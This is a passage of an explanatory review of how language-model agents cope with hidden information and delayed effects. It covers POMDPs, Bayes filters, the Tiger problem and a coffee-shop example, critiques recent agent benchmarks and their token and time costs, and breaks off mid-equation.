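# Language-model agents under partial observability and delayed effects: reliability, and the time and token cost of structured reasoning

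## How an agent acts when it cannot see everything and results come late

A language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation of it. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, reading an observation, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task ends. Researchers and companies use agents to work on software projects, use websites and, in simulation, run shops and warehouses. Two conditions make this work hard. Under partial observability, the agent cannot fully determine the state of its environment from what it sees. Under delayed effects, a consequence of an action occurs, or becomes visible, only after the agent has made further decisions. Developers often respond by having the agent reason in writing, make a plan or keep notes between observing and acting. These steps take time and computation, and it is not obvious in advance that they help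 enough to justify it.

### Tokens, context and the agent loop

Models work on tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Anthropic's September 2026 product page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, equates one million tokens with roughly 555,000 words for its newer Claude models and about 750,000 for its older ones. The same text therefore takes about 35% more tokens on a newer model, so token counts from different models are only roughly comparable.

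The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, input and output together. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens and a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, reasoning that a model writes before answering takes up space in the window and is billed at the output rate, and accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up.

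*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent runs. Software assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task, and a list of tools the model may call. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model.

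Because the whole text goes back to the model at each step, the total number of tokens it reads grows much faster than the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens over 10 steps and 5.05 million over 100 steps, about 92 times as many. Providers reduce the computation by storing the results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and Bolin notes that the computation needed to run the model then grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. When the text nears the limit of the window, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction.

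The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Most of what researchers know about structured reasoning comes from comparing agents that use the same model and differ only in whether the harness prompts it to reason before each action.

### Trials and step limits

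A trial is one complete attempt at a task. Testers repeat each task because model outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic also separates the record of a trial from its outcome. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, tested six agents on variants of an old planning puzzle in which a monkey must move and climb boxes to reach a banana. Each agent had 100 trials per variant. A trial succeeded if the monkey reached the banana within 300 steps, and failed if the agent exceeded that limit or declared that it was giving up. A step is a command to the monkey, such as walking, climbing or grabbing a box. Reasoning does not count as a step, so an agent that writes ten pages before each move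 gets the same 300 steps as one that writes nothing, but uses more time and tokens.

### A shopkeeper who never sees demand

Suppose an agent runs a shop that sells bags of coffee for a 26-week season. Each Monday a delivery arrives, and the agent reads how many bags are on the shelf and how many sold last week, then decides how many to order. Each order takes three weeks to arrive. Each sale earns $10, and each bag left over at the end of a week costs $1 to store. About 20 people a week want a bag in quiet periods and about 40 in busy ones, but the agent isn't told which kind of period it is in.

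The *hidden state* is the level of demand. The *observation* is the Monday report. If there were 25 bags on the shelf and all of them sold, 25 customers may have come, or 60, because the report doesn't record those who left without buying. The *action* is the order. Its *effect* is the delivery three weeks later and the sales it makes possible. Until then, the stock on the shelf doesn't show whether the order was good. The *score* is the season's total profit. To classify results as successes or failures, a tester must also choose a cut-off, such as $4,500, and the agent's success rate depends on that choice.

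Suppose weekly demand jumps from exactly 20 bags to exactly 40 in week 10. The shelf holds 25 bags, so the shop turns 15 people away. On the Monday of week 11, the agent sees an empty shelf, correctly guesses that demand has risen, and orders 40 bags, which arrive in week 14. The deliveries for weeks 11, 12 and 13 were already set at 20 bags each, so the shop loses another 60 sales. Even though the agent responds correctly at the first opportunity, the shop loses 75 sales, or $750. If the agent waits two more weeks to be sure, the shop loses 40 more sales.

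Two recent simulators have a similar structure. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), the agent manages replenishment for an electronics importer over 26 weeks. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and every unit of missed demand costs $20. Six processes are hidden from the agent, including port congestion and a supplier's health. The agent's orders affect how much each shock costs but never the processes themselves.

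*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) drops that last simplification. Its agent buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days, starting each morning with a fresh context and any notes it left itself. As in the coffee shop, the agent can't see how much walk-in demand it loses when shelves are empty. In two-thirds of the tasks, restaurant customers who receive short deliveries also order less in later weeks, so the agent has to interpret demand that its own past mistakes have changed. Three weeks of 10% shortfalls eventually reduce these customers' order volume by two-thirds.

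### The same shop in symbols

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions when the decision-maker sees everything. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation; a set of actions; a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action; and a reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. This condition can hold even when an order placed two weeks ago has yet to arrive, as long as the current state includes the orders on their way.

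A partially observable Markov decision process adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set of observations and an observation rule, which sets the probability of each observation given the new state and the last action. The decision-maker receives the observation instead of the state. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) writes the process as (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, μ₀).

| Symbol | Name | In the coffee shop |
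|---|---|---|
| S | states | bags on the shelf, the two orders still on their way, the level of demand |
| A | actions | how many bags to order |
| O | observations | the Monday count of bags; last week's sales follow by subtraction |
| T | transition rule | how stock and the level of demand change from week to week |
| Z | observation rule | the count is exact, and the level of demand is missing from it |
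| R | reward | the week's expected profit: $10 per sale, less $1 per bag left over |
| γ | discount factor | how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one |
| μ₀ | starting probabilities | how likely each state is on the first Monday |

Written out, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s, and Z(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent then observes o. For the shop, let xₜ be the bags on the shelf after the delivery in week t, Dₜ the number of people who want one, and qₜ the order placed that week. Then

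xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − min(xₜ, Dₜ) + qₜ₋₂.

Both difficulties appear in this equation. Demand is only partially observable because sales are min(xₜ, Dₜ), so once demand reaches the stock on the shelf, any further demand leaves the result unchanged. Orders have delayed effects because qₜ₋₂, the delivery for week t + 1, is ordered three weeks before it arrives. The agent's own orders also affect what it can learn, since sales show the full demand only when there is enough stock to meet it.

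The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. For tasks with a definite end, *NeSyFS* (Xu and Fekri, 2026) uses a simpler version with a fixed maximum number of steps, no discount, and a reward only at the finish to mark whether the task succeeded. This version is a better fit for trials that end in success or failure, while the discounted version fits the coffee shop, which has weekly profits.

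At time t, the agent has a history of actions and observations, hₜ = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ). A policy is a rule that turns a history into a probability for each action. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe a language-model agent as a three-part policy in which software writes the history as text, the model continues the text, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation. If the history outgrows the context window, the agent acts on only part of it. Classical theory replaces the whole history with a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state.

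On this description, written reasoning and scratchpads change the text between history and action but supply no new observations. More reasoning may help an agent find something it overlooked in its records. But if a shelf was empty and nobody counted the customers, reasoning cannot recover the missing count, and the agent can at best decide to order more and look again.

### Hidden information, randomness, delay and length

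People often call a task "long-horizon" or "uncertain" when they mean one of four different things. Small changes to the coffee shop example isolate each one.

Information can be hidden even when nothing is random or delayed. Suppose exactly 30 people want coffee every week, deliveries arrive the same morning, and the season lasts four weeks, but the agent does not know the number 30. It can learn the number from one order large enough to leave some coffee unsold. A hardware-stock task in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) is similar. Demand over six days follows a fixed path that the agent cannot see, and probing a product reveals its whole path.

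Now suppose that a fair coin decides each week whether 20 or 40 people come, and that the agent knows this, sees every customer and gets its deliveries at once. The agent still cannot predict next week's demand, and investigating further would not help. Keeping spare stock would. Stocking 40 bags wastes $20 on storage in weeks when 20 people come, while stocking 20 loses $200 in sales in weeks when 40 come. Jia and colleagues add similar randomness to one group of the monkey puzzles: a box may collapse under the monkey's weight to between 50% and 70% of its height.

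The agent faces delay alone when it knows the full schedule of demand, 20 a week until week 10 and 40 from then on, but deliveries again take three weeks. It has to place the first order for 40 in week 7, while demand is still 20. Simple arithmetic gives this date, but an agent that responds only to current demand will order too late.

A long task can cause an agent to fail even when nothing is hidden and results come quickly. Suppose the shop stocks 1,000 products, all with known demand and same-day delivery, and the agent must fill in one form for each. If it gets 99.9% of forms right and its errors are independent, it completes the whole list without a mistake only about 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) varies length and difficulty separately, by changing the number of items the agent must fill in and the number of misleading candidates. Scores fell as either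 number rose.

Delay and hidden information are easily confused. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a study of ordering with language models, describes stock in transit as "hidden" when deliveries take longer. This is imprecise, because an agent that has recorded its orders and can rely on the delivery time knows what is coming. The stock is hidden only when the display leaves out information or the supplier is unreliable. In *SabreAgent* (2026), for example, the ordering policy sees only the total goods in transit, without their dates. It knows the promised delivery time, but that promise may not hold, and orders can be lost altogether. *G-Sim* (2025) rightly lists the two conditions separately for its simulated retailer, where shipments on the way are out of view and orders arrive after a fixed wait.

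Test designers combine the conditions differently, which affects what a score can mean. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that many tests with incomplete observations leave out noise in how the environment responds, and introduces a test with both. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having an agent run a simulated start-up for a year, over hundreds of turns, with clients of unknown honesty and delayed feedback. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting capital of $200,000. These results measure how well the models run a simulated company, but the totals alone cannot show whether the other nine fell short because they missed information, did not wait for results, or made a mistake somewhere along the way.

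### The price of thinking first

The monkey experiments measured how written reasoning affects success, time and token use. In the easiest version of the puzzle, an agent that only observed and acted succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, averaging 14 seconds and 11,600 tokens per trial. An agent that reasoned in writing before every action also succeeded in 99, but averaged 40 seconds and 17,000 tokens. In the hard version, the first agent never succeeded, while the reasoning agent succeeded in 53 of 100 trials. The reasoning agent averaged nearly 18 minutes and 4.5 million tokens per trial, compared with 49 seconds and 187,000 tokens for the first agent.

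Even the low time and token use of the agent that never succeeded is misleading. Its trials averaged 27 of the 300 allowed steps, so it must have given up in nearly all of them, and quitting early reduces the time and tokens used per trial.

Those two comparisons are easy to judge, because reasoning brought no benefit in the easy puzzle and was indispensable in the hard one. But Jia and colleagues also tested an agent on the hard puzzle that could choose when to reason. It succeeded in 37% of trials and used an average of 2.1 million tokens. With notes and a revisable plan added, it succeeded in 66% and used 4.2 million, so doubling the tokens multiplied the success rate by about 1.8. Someone with only one attempt at an important task would presumably accept the extra token use. Someone who can start again after a failure, losing nothing but the tokens, might do better with two attempts using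 the simpler agent than with one using the notes and plan. How should one judge whether extra reasoning is worthwhile when it raises both the success rate and the number of tokens used per trial?

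## Partial observability: acting on a belief instead of a known state

Whether extra reasoning is worth its tokens depends partly on what information the agent has. Reasoning cannot replace a missing observation, so the agent must either act on a guess or take actions to gather more information. Classical theory describes the best possible guess exactly, which makes it a useful standard for language-model agents, although few real tasks provide all the information the theory requires.

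### Six ways for information to be missing

The coffee shop can illustrate all six.

| Problem | In the coffee shop | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Out of view | Nobody has counted the bags in the back room | Going to look |
| Noisy | A door sensor counts customers, sometimes too many and sometimes too few | Taking more readings |
| Biased | The door sensor always counts ten people too few | Checking it against something else |
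| Ambiguous | Sales of 30 fit a strong quiet week or a weak busy one | An observation that separates the two |
| Outdated | On Friday the agent relies on Monday's count | Looking again |
| Hidden by the agent's own actions | The agent stocked 25 bags and sold out, so it can't tell how many more people wanted one | Stocking more |

An agent seeking more evidence has to know whether its observations are noisy, biased or incomplete. Averaging nine independent readings reduces a typical random error of about six people to about two. Averaging doesn't help if the sensor always misses ten people, because the average will also be ten too low and the agent will only become more confident in a wrong number. In some versions of the monkey puzzle, the agent cannot see the box sizes, and one look may be enough to learn them.

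### The Bayes filter

The Bayes filter is the rule for keeping a belief state up to date. Suppose an agent with belief b takes action a and then observes o. The filter first predicts how the state may have changed:

p(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

It then corrects the prediction. It multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce the observation, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

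b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) p(s′) / Σₓ Z(o | x, a) p(x).

Suppose the shopkeeper puts the chance of a busy period at 20%, and each week there is a 10% chance of switching from busy to quiet or from quiet to busy. The predicted chance of a busy period next week is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Then a shelf of 25 bags sells out, which happens in, say, 99% of busy weeks and 15% of quiet ones. Multiplying each state's predicted chance by its sell-out rate gives 0.26 × 0.99 = 0.257 for busy and 0.74 × 0.15 = 0.111 for quiet. The updated chance of a busy period is therefore 0.257 / 0.368, or about 0.70.

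If a small order had put only five bags on the shelf, they would have sold out in practically any week. Both multipliers would have been close to one, so the sellout would have provided almost no evidence and the belief would have stayed at about 0.26.

Both steps are necessary if the state can change between observations. Without the prediction step, the shopkeeper would arrive at 0.62 instead of 0.70. Chattopadhayay and Halder left that step out of an earlier version of their algorithm and have since restored it.

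### Why the belief is enough

A belief can be far shorter than the history behind it, yet an agent that knows the belief can choose as well as one that remembers everything. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. With one decision left, the expected reward of an action is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. With two decisions left, the agent must also consider what it may observe next and what it would then believe. The filter computes both from the current belief and the action, so the best choice again depends only on b. The same step extends the result to any number of decisions. In symbols, the most an agent can expect to earn from belief b is

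V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ],

where b′ is the filter's output after action a and observation o, and P(o | b, a) is the denominator of the correction step.

All of this assumes that the transition rule T and the observation rule Z are correct. The method Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman present in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* finds good strategies "given a complete model of the environment". Even with correct rules, choosing actions well is much harder than updating the belief. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 6¹⁰ histories of ten steps, about 60 million. For tasks of a fixed length, finding the exact best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so practical planners use approximations.

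### The Tiger problem

The standard small example comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the treasure's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Chattopadhayay and Halder use these values, and Sutton and Barto's lecture slides, *Partial Observability*, give the same 85%. In the version described here, the game ends when the agent opens a door.

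The agent starts at 50-50. One growl from the left raises its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85. A second gives 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97. If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

An agent that acts after one growl loses 6.5 points on average, even though it is right 85% of the time, because breaking even requires a belief of 0.91. Acting after two growls gains about 6.7 points on average.

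Each growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls came from one side than the other. Hearing left, right, left, left produces the same belief as hearing left, left, so the agent doesn't need to store which sequence it heard.

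The following table compares rules for how long the agent should listen, each of the form "open once one side leads by this many growls", with no discounting of later points.

| Lead | Belief | Value of opening | Average listens | Value of the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

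The agent scores best when it acts on a lead of three growls. Waiting for a fourth makes it slightly safer, but the extra listening loses more points than the remaining risk does. The agent loses points by waiting too little or too long, so gathering more information first is not always better.

### The case for keeping the belief outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder use this theory to argue for a particular design. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

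1. The best action depends on the history only through the belief.
2. Two histories can imply the same belief and still be different texts, as with the two sequences of growls above.
3. A language model responds to the text, so its choice of action can differ between them.
4. If nothing carries the belief forward from step to step, the model has to work it out again from the text at every call, and does so unreliably.
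5. Software outside the model should therefore run the Bayes filter and show the model only the belief, without the log of past actions and observations.

It is a theorem that an agent needs only its belief to choose the best action. A model may respond differently to two texts that imply the same belief, but this inconsistency doesn't necessarily reduce its reward. For example, an agent that switches between two equally good actions loses nothing by it. Consistency doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In the tiger problem, an agent that always opens the left door treats equal beliefs equally, yet it meets the tiger half the time. The argument therefore depends on the claim that models are bad at working out beliefs from a log, which only experiments can establish.

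Chattopadhayay and Halder also overstate what the design guarantees. They write in their abstract that the combined system inherits the optimality guarantees of classical theory, but acknowledge later that nothing makes the language model's choices optimal. The later statement is right, because a correct filter supplies a correct belief but the model may still act badly on it, a failure known as the knowing-doing gap.

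The Tiger experiment compared three agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the same 40 games. Every game began with one free growl. The first agent saw only the latest growl, the second wrote and updated its own belief in words, and the third saw the filter's probabilities.

| Agent | Games won | Listens after the free growl | Average score | Model calls | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
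| Latest growl only | 32 | 0 | −12.0 | 1.00 | 459 | 4.1 |
| Belief in its own words | 32 | 0 | −12.0 | 1.00 | 249 | 0.9 |
| Filter's belief | 38 | 1.45 | +3.1 | 2.45 | 1,270 | 9.4 |

Listens, scores, calls, tokens and seconds are averages per game, and the scores discount later points by 5% a step. The agent with the filter used 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent that saw only the latest growl, mostly because it took more turns. It used about 520 tokens per call, against 459. The agent with the filter behaved much like the rule "open at a lead of two", which would win 97% of games with an average of 1.7 further listens. This is expected, because the prompt told all three agents to maximize the *immediate* expected reward. Each listen subtracts 1 point, so an agent that follows that instruction should listen until its belief passes 0.90 and then open, without waiting for the third growl,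 even though that growl is worth the extra listen.

The comparison is weaker evidence for the filter than it seems, because the filter had the 15% error rate of listening built in, while the prompts for the other two agents never mentioned it. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of an explicit belief from the benefit of knowing how reliable the evidence is. Adding one sentence about the error rate to those prompts might have closed much of the gap. The agent that saw only the latest growl was also bound to do poorly, because it had no memory of earlier growls and so couldn't accumulate evidence.

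A more important gap is that Chattopadhayay and Halder did not test an agent that acts on a full log, the kind of agent the argument is directed at. They planned this test but did not run it, citing the cost. They also could not check on Tiger whether agents act differently on histories that imply the same belief, because the games produced no suitable pairs. When they reran the agent with the filter on 25 games with the same settings, it won 21 (84%).

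A larger task simulated an attack on a network of six machines. Each machine is either vulnerable or not, which gives 64 possible states, and the agent can scan a machine before attacking it. The agent that kept a belief in its own words had the highest average score, +7.9, against −2.8 for the agent with the filter and −5.4 for the agent that saw only the latest scan. The margins of error overlap so much that none of these differences means much. The agent with the filter used about 23,000 tokens per game, and the other two used around 17,000 each.

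### When the model of the world is wrong

A designer using the filter has to supply T and Z. These fit on a few lines for Tiger, but nobody has them for a wholesaler's customers or a software project. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

Hiding the log does real harm when the filter assumes the wrong hearing accuracy. Suppose the agent hears correctly only 60% of the time but the filter assumes 85%. The growls alternate between left and right ten times, and then the agent hears two more from the left. Left leads by two, so the filter reports a 0.97 probability that the tiger is on the left, the same as it would after only two growls, both from the left. An agent that sees only this belief opens the right-hand door. The true probability is 0.69, and opening that door scores −24 points on average.

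The log contains good evidence that the filter's model is wrong. Five disagreeing pairs in a row would occur in about one game in 930 with 85% accuracy, but in about one in 40 with 60% accuracy. The belief retains none of this evidence. Whether two histories imply the same belief depends on the model, so the argument for discarding the log holds only if the model is right.

A standard repair, which Chattopadhayay and Halder describe, is to treat the unknown accuracy as part of the hidden state. If the agent starts out thinking 85% and 60% equally likely, two matching growls give a belief of 0.86 and the twelve-growl sequence gives 0.71. The filter now distinguishes the two histories, although the agent would keep listening in both cases. But the repair doubles the number of possible states, and the designer must still have anticipated that the hearing might be poor. For mistakes that nobody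 anticipated, the evidence survives only in the log. Chattopadhayay and Halder predict that showing the model both the belief and the log would make its decisions less consistent, but they did not test this either.

### Keeping facts instead of probabilities

Xu and Fekri also keep the agent's picture of the world outside the model, without requiring T or Z. Their system, NeSyFS, stores short facts in a knowledge graph, such as an apple's location on a side table. After each observation, the language model extracts new facts and identifies which old ones they replace. For example, when the agent walks from a cabinet to a fridge, the agent's new location replaces its old one. Before each action, the system retrieves the facts relevant to the task and gives them to the model in place of the history.

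Xu and Fekri call this a belief state, but it contains no probabilities. It handles outdated information well because it was built to replace old facts, but it handles noise badly. After a growl from the left and then one from the right, a store that records the tiger's location would replace left with right, when the correct belief is 50-50. Recording each growl as an event would avoid this mistake, but it would turn the store back into a log.

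The full NeSyFS system did well on three text-based benchmarks. With GPT-5, it completed 94% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 78% for both an agent that reasoned over its whole history and one that kept a written summary. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, the figures were 69% for NeSyFS and 36% for each of the other two. However, NeSyFS also checks each proposed action by taking a vote among five samples, and searches several steps ahead when its proposals keep failing. These features add a lot of computation, so we can't tell from the success rates how much the store of facts contributed.

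A narrower test by Xu and Fekri isolates the effect better. They had GPT-5 judge whether individual actions served the task and compared its answers with human labels. On ALFWorld, it made 57 errors when it read the full history, 52 with a summary and 42 with the retrieved facts. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, the counts were 87, 89 and 61. This is some evidence that raw logs distract models, and it suggests that a tidy record can help even without probabilities.

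### When looking is free

An accurate record doesn't ensure that an agent uses it well, as Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) found with mazes in *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*. Nine language models each steered a simulated robot through grids of 19 by 21 cells. At every step, software gave the model a map showing the robot's position, the goal and all the cells within two squares of the robot's path so far, with question marks elsewhere. Walls never moved and the sensor never erred, so the map contained everything the robot had learned about the maze. The only history the model saw was the previous map and move. Chattopadhayay and Halder recommend a similar arrangement.

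A run failed if the robot had not reached the goal after 400 moves. Without worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B reached it in all three mazes. The table gives average moves for successful runs.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 48 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | never arrived | 56 |

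These two models succeeded in all 13 runs in each condition, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 80%. The shortest route is also an unfair target, since a robot that can't see the maze has to enter some dead ends. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left out conventional route-planning software, which would have shown how many moves a good planner needs with the same partial map. The results therefore don't show how much of GPT-5's detour in the medium maze was avoidable.

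When the task was to reveal as much of the medium maze as possible, moving at random uncovered 46% of it, while Llama-3.3-70B uncovered 16%. Many of the weaker models favored moving up and right, reached a corner, and repeated the same few moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred. Missing information can't explain this, because the map clearly marked the unexplored cells.

Hiding the log may have made the loops harder to escape, because a model given the same map at the same square has no record that it was there 20 moves ago. A flawed policy needs that record, though a perfect one wouldn't, since it would never return to a square without new information. Restoring the whole history apparently wouldn't solve the problem, as Sandfuchs and colleagues report that longer histories also caused looping and distraction. A simple count of visits to each square might have worked better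 than either hiding the log or restoring all of it.

### When looking costs something

In the mazes, moving was enough to reveal new cells, so the models never had to decide whether to use up a resource for information. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) introduces a game that requires this decision. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only a 5 by 5 window around itself. It can use energy to see further for one step or to reveal hidden cells nearby, but its movements become less reliable when its energy runs low.

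The game combines most of the ways information can be missing. It may misreport up to 20% of the cells in view, hazards spread after the agent has seen them, and some tiles have effects that the agent can learn only by trying them. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent somewhere else. After 100 steps, the agent's controls change.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. The best success rates were 50% on the smallest grid (Gemini 3 Pro), 42% on the middle one (Gemini 3 Flash) and 38% on the largest (Gemini 3 Pro). With 50 games per condition, a ten-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka observe that the ranking changes with grid size, but those changes may also be mostly due to chance.

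GPT-5 mini paid for information most often in the early steps. On the largest grid, it won in 42 steps on average, compared with 85 for the larger GPT-5.2. These averages cover only the games that each model won, so they are weak evidence for looking first, although Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret them as support for it. GPT-5 mini won less often than the other three leading models on the two smaller grids, and a model that wins mainly the short, easy games will look efficient whatever its strategy. GPT-5 mini's success rates of 34%, 22% and 30% give no sign that looking early made it more likely to win.

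At the other extreme, Qwen3 gathered very little information. It mostly tried out tiles in the first few steps, and won one game in 150. But its reasoning mode was off, while the other models reasoned before each move, so its failure can't be attributed to poor information gathering alone.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one complication at a time with the others switched off. As the share of hidden cells rose, GPT-5 mini went from never paying to reveal cells to doing so an average of 2.6 times per game, which is a sensible adjustment. The success rates from these tests are too erratic to use, because each is based on five games and a single win changes it by 20 percentage points. Some models even appear to improve when their observations get noisier.

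### Testing assumptions before planning

To learn whether gathering information helps, it is better to hold the model fixed and change the procedure than to compare different models, each with its own habits. Fang and Ke did this in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*. Their agent, InfoSeeker, first designs small experiments to check its understanding of the environment. It carries them out, summarizes what it learned, and then plans. If the plan fails, it starts again with new experiments. All these actions count toward a limit of 100 steps, so here too, gathering information leaves fewer steps for carrying out the plan.

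Each task has an ordinary version and one that breaks a natural assumption. In the second version, for example, a robot arm's controls are off by a constant amount, a robot told to go left goes right, or the labels on paint tubes are wrong. These are cases of bias, so repeating the same action doesn't help, and a Bayes filter with the obvious model would produce wrong beliefs. The agent receives only a description of the goal and the possible actions, and must discover the rest.

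The abstract reports a gain of 74 percentage points. That figure matches the result for the miscalibrated arm with Gemini Flash 2.0, where InfoSeeker succeeded in 80% of trials and the best of four other agents in 6%. With GPT-4o, InfoSeeker succeeded in 22% of trials on the same task and the best other agent in 12%. The table below compares InfoSeeker with the best other agent in each altered task, in percent.

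| Altered task | Gemini Flash 2.0 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with an offset | 80 v. 6 | 22 v. 12 |
| Reversed controls | 46 v. 18 | 44 v. 8 |
| Wrong paint labels | 14 v. 6 | 36 v. 10 |
| Dirty paint container | 80 v. 60 | 78 v. 76 |
| One stack of blocks, unknown inventory | 62 v. 22 | 34 v. 20 |
| Several stacks, unknown inventory | 34 v. 36 | 26 v. 50 |

InfoSeeker outperformed the other agents in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the ordinary versions, where there was nothing to discover, it mostly did about as well as the best alternative, so the checking did little to reduce its performance. Fang and Ke also gave the other agents the warning that InfoSeeker receives, that earlier failures might come from a misunderstanding of the environment. With this warning, they scored between 4% and 28% on the single-stack task, while InfoSeeker scored 62% in the same comparison. Telling an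 agent that its assumptions may be wrong evidently helps much less than having it test them before it plans on them.

Information gathering can save time. When Fang and Ke limited each trial to one minute instead of 100 steps, InfoSeeker solved 98% of the altered single-stack tasks. Its best rival, a planner that starts afresh after each failure, solved 62%, and an agent that reasons before each action solved 30%. These two older methods ranked in the opposite order under the step limit, where the planner solved none of the tasks and the reasoning agent solved 22%, the most of any rival.

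The single-stack task is a favorable case because one look at the inventory supplies the missing fact. With several stacks, InfoSeeker did no better than the best alternative on one model and much worse on the other. Fang and Ke traced most of these failures to the summarizing step, where the agent drew false or irrelevant conclusions from the experiments it had run, which led to flawed plans.

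## Delayed effects: when the result of an action arrives late

InfoSeeker could test an assumption and see the result at the next step, but the agent in the coffee shop has to wait weeks. If it places an unusually large order to find out how many people want coffee, the bags arrive three weeks later and the sales figures a week after that. The agent has to place three more orders before it sees the result.

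### What can arrive late

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes delays in observing the state, carrying out an action and collecting a reward. A choice can also have a delayed effect by removing an option that the agent will need later.

| Problem | In the coffee shop | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed observation | Monday's count reaches the agent two weeks late | Estimate what has changed since |
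| Delayed physical effect | An order takes three weeks to arrive | Keep track of what is on its way |
| Delayed reward | Customers take coffee now and pay at the end of the season | Work out which decisions earned the money |
| Closed option | The agent signs a season-long contract, and a cheaper supplier appears in week 10 | Check what a choice rules out before making it |

An agent that knows the rules can handle a delayed reward mostly by keeping track of its actions and when their results are due. But an agent that has to learn the rules can't tell from a single reward after 20 orders which of those orders were good. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

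An agent can lose an option through bad luck, as in the monkey puzzle, where a box that collapses under the monkey may leave it unable to build a high enough stack. It can also lose one by acting too late. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a case of this from office software. A tool gives the agent something it will need later, such as a download link that expires after a set time and stops working if a single character changes. The tasks run on a simulated clock, and a program checks whether the agent used each item in time and unaltered. Of the 38 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 77 successes in 99 trials. Successive versions of GPT-5 scored 23%, 71%, 49% and 75%, so newer models were not reliably better. These scores don't measure the handling of time alone, because 24 of the 33 tasks combine a deadline with exact copying, and an agent that meets the deadline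 can still fail by altering the item.

An agent can be good at waiting for a known larger payoff and still handle delayed effects badly, because waiting doesn't require it to discover an effect or keep track of one. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or get two by waiting. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one point and stop, or continue toward two points at the end. Agents took the early point in 17.6% of 84,540 trials. Most of the prompts also gave the agent an age or an attitude to marshmallows, including a craving for them, so the figure is weak evidence of how ordinary agents behave.

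### Adding pending effects to the state

Suppose two shops each have 25 bags on the shelf, but one will receive 40 more next Monday and the other will receive none. Even if both place the same order today, their stocks will differ next week, so the shelf count alone doesn't satisfy the Markov condition.

The standard repair is to add the pending orders to the state. If m actions are still waiting to take effect, the enlarged state is

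(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₘ),

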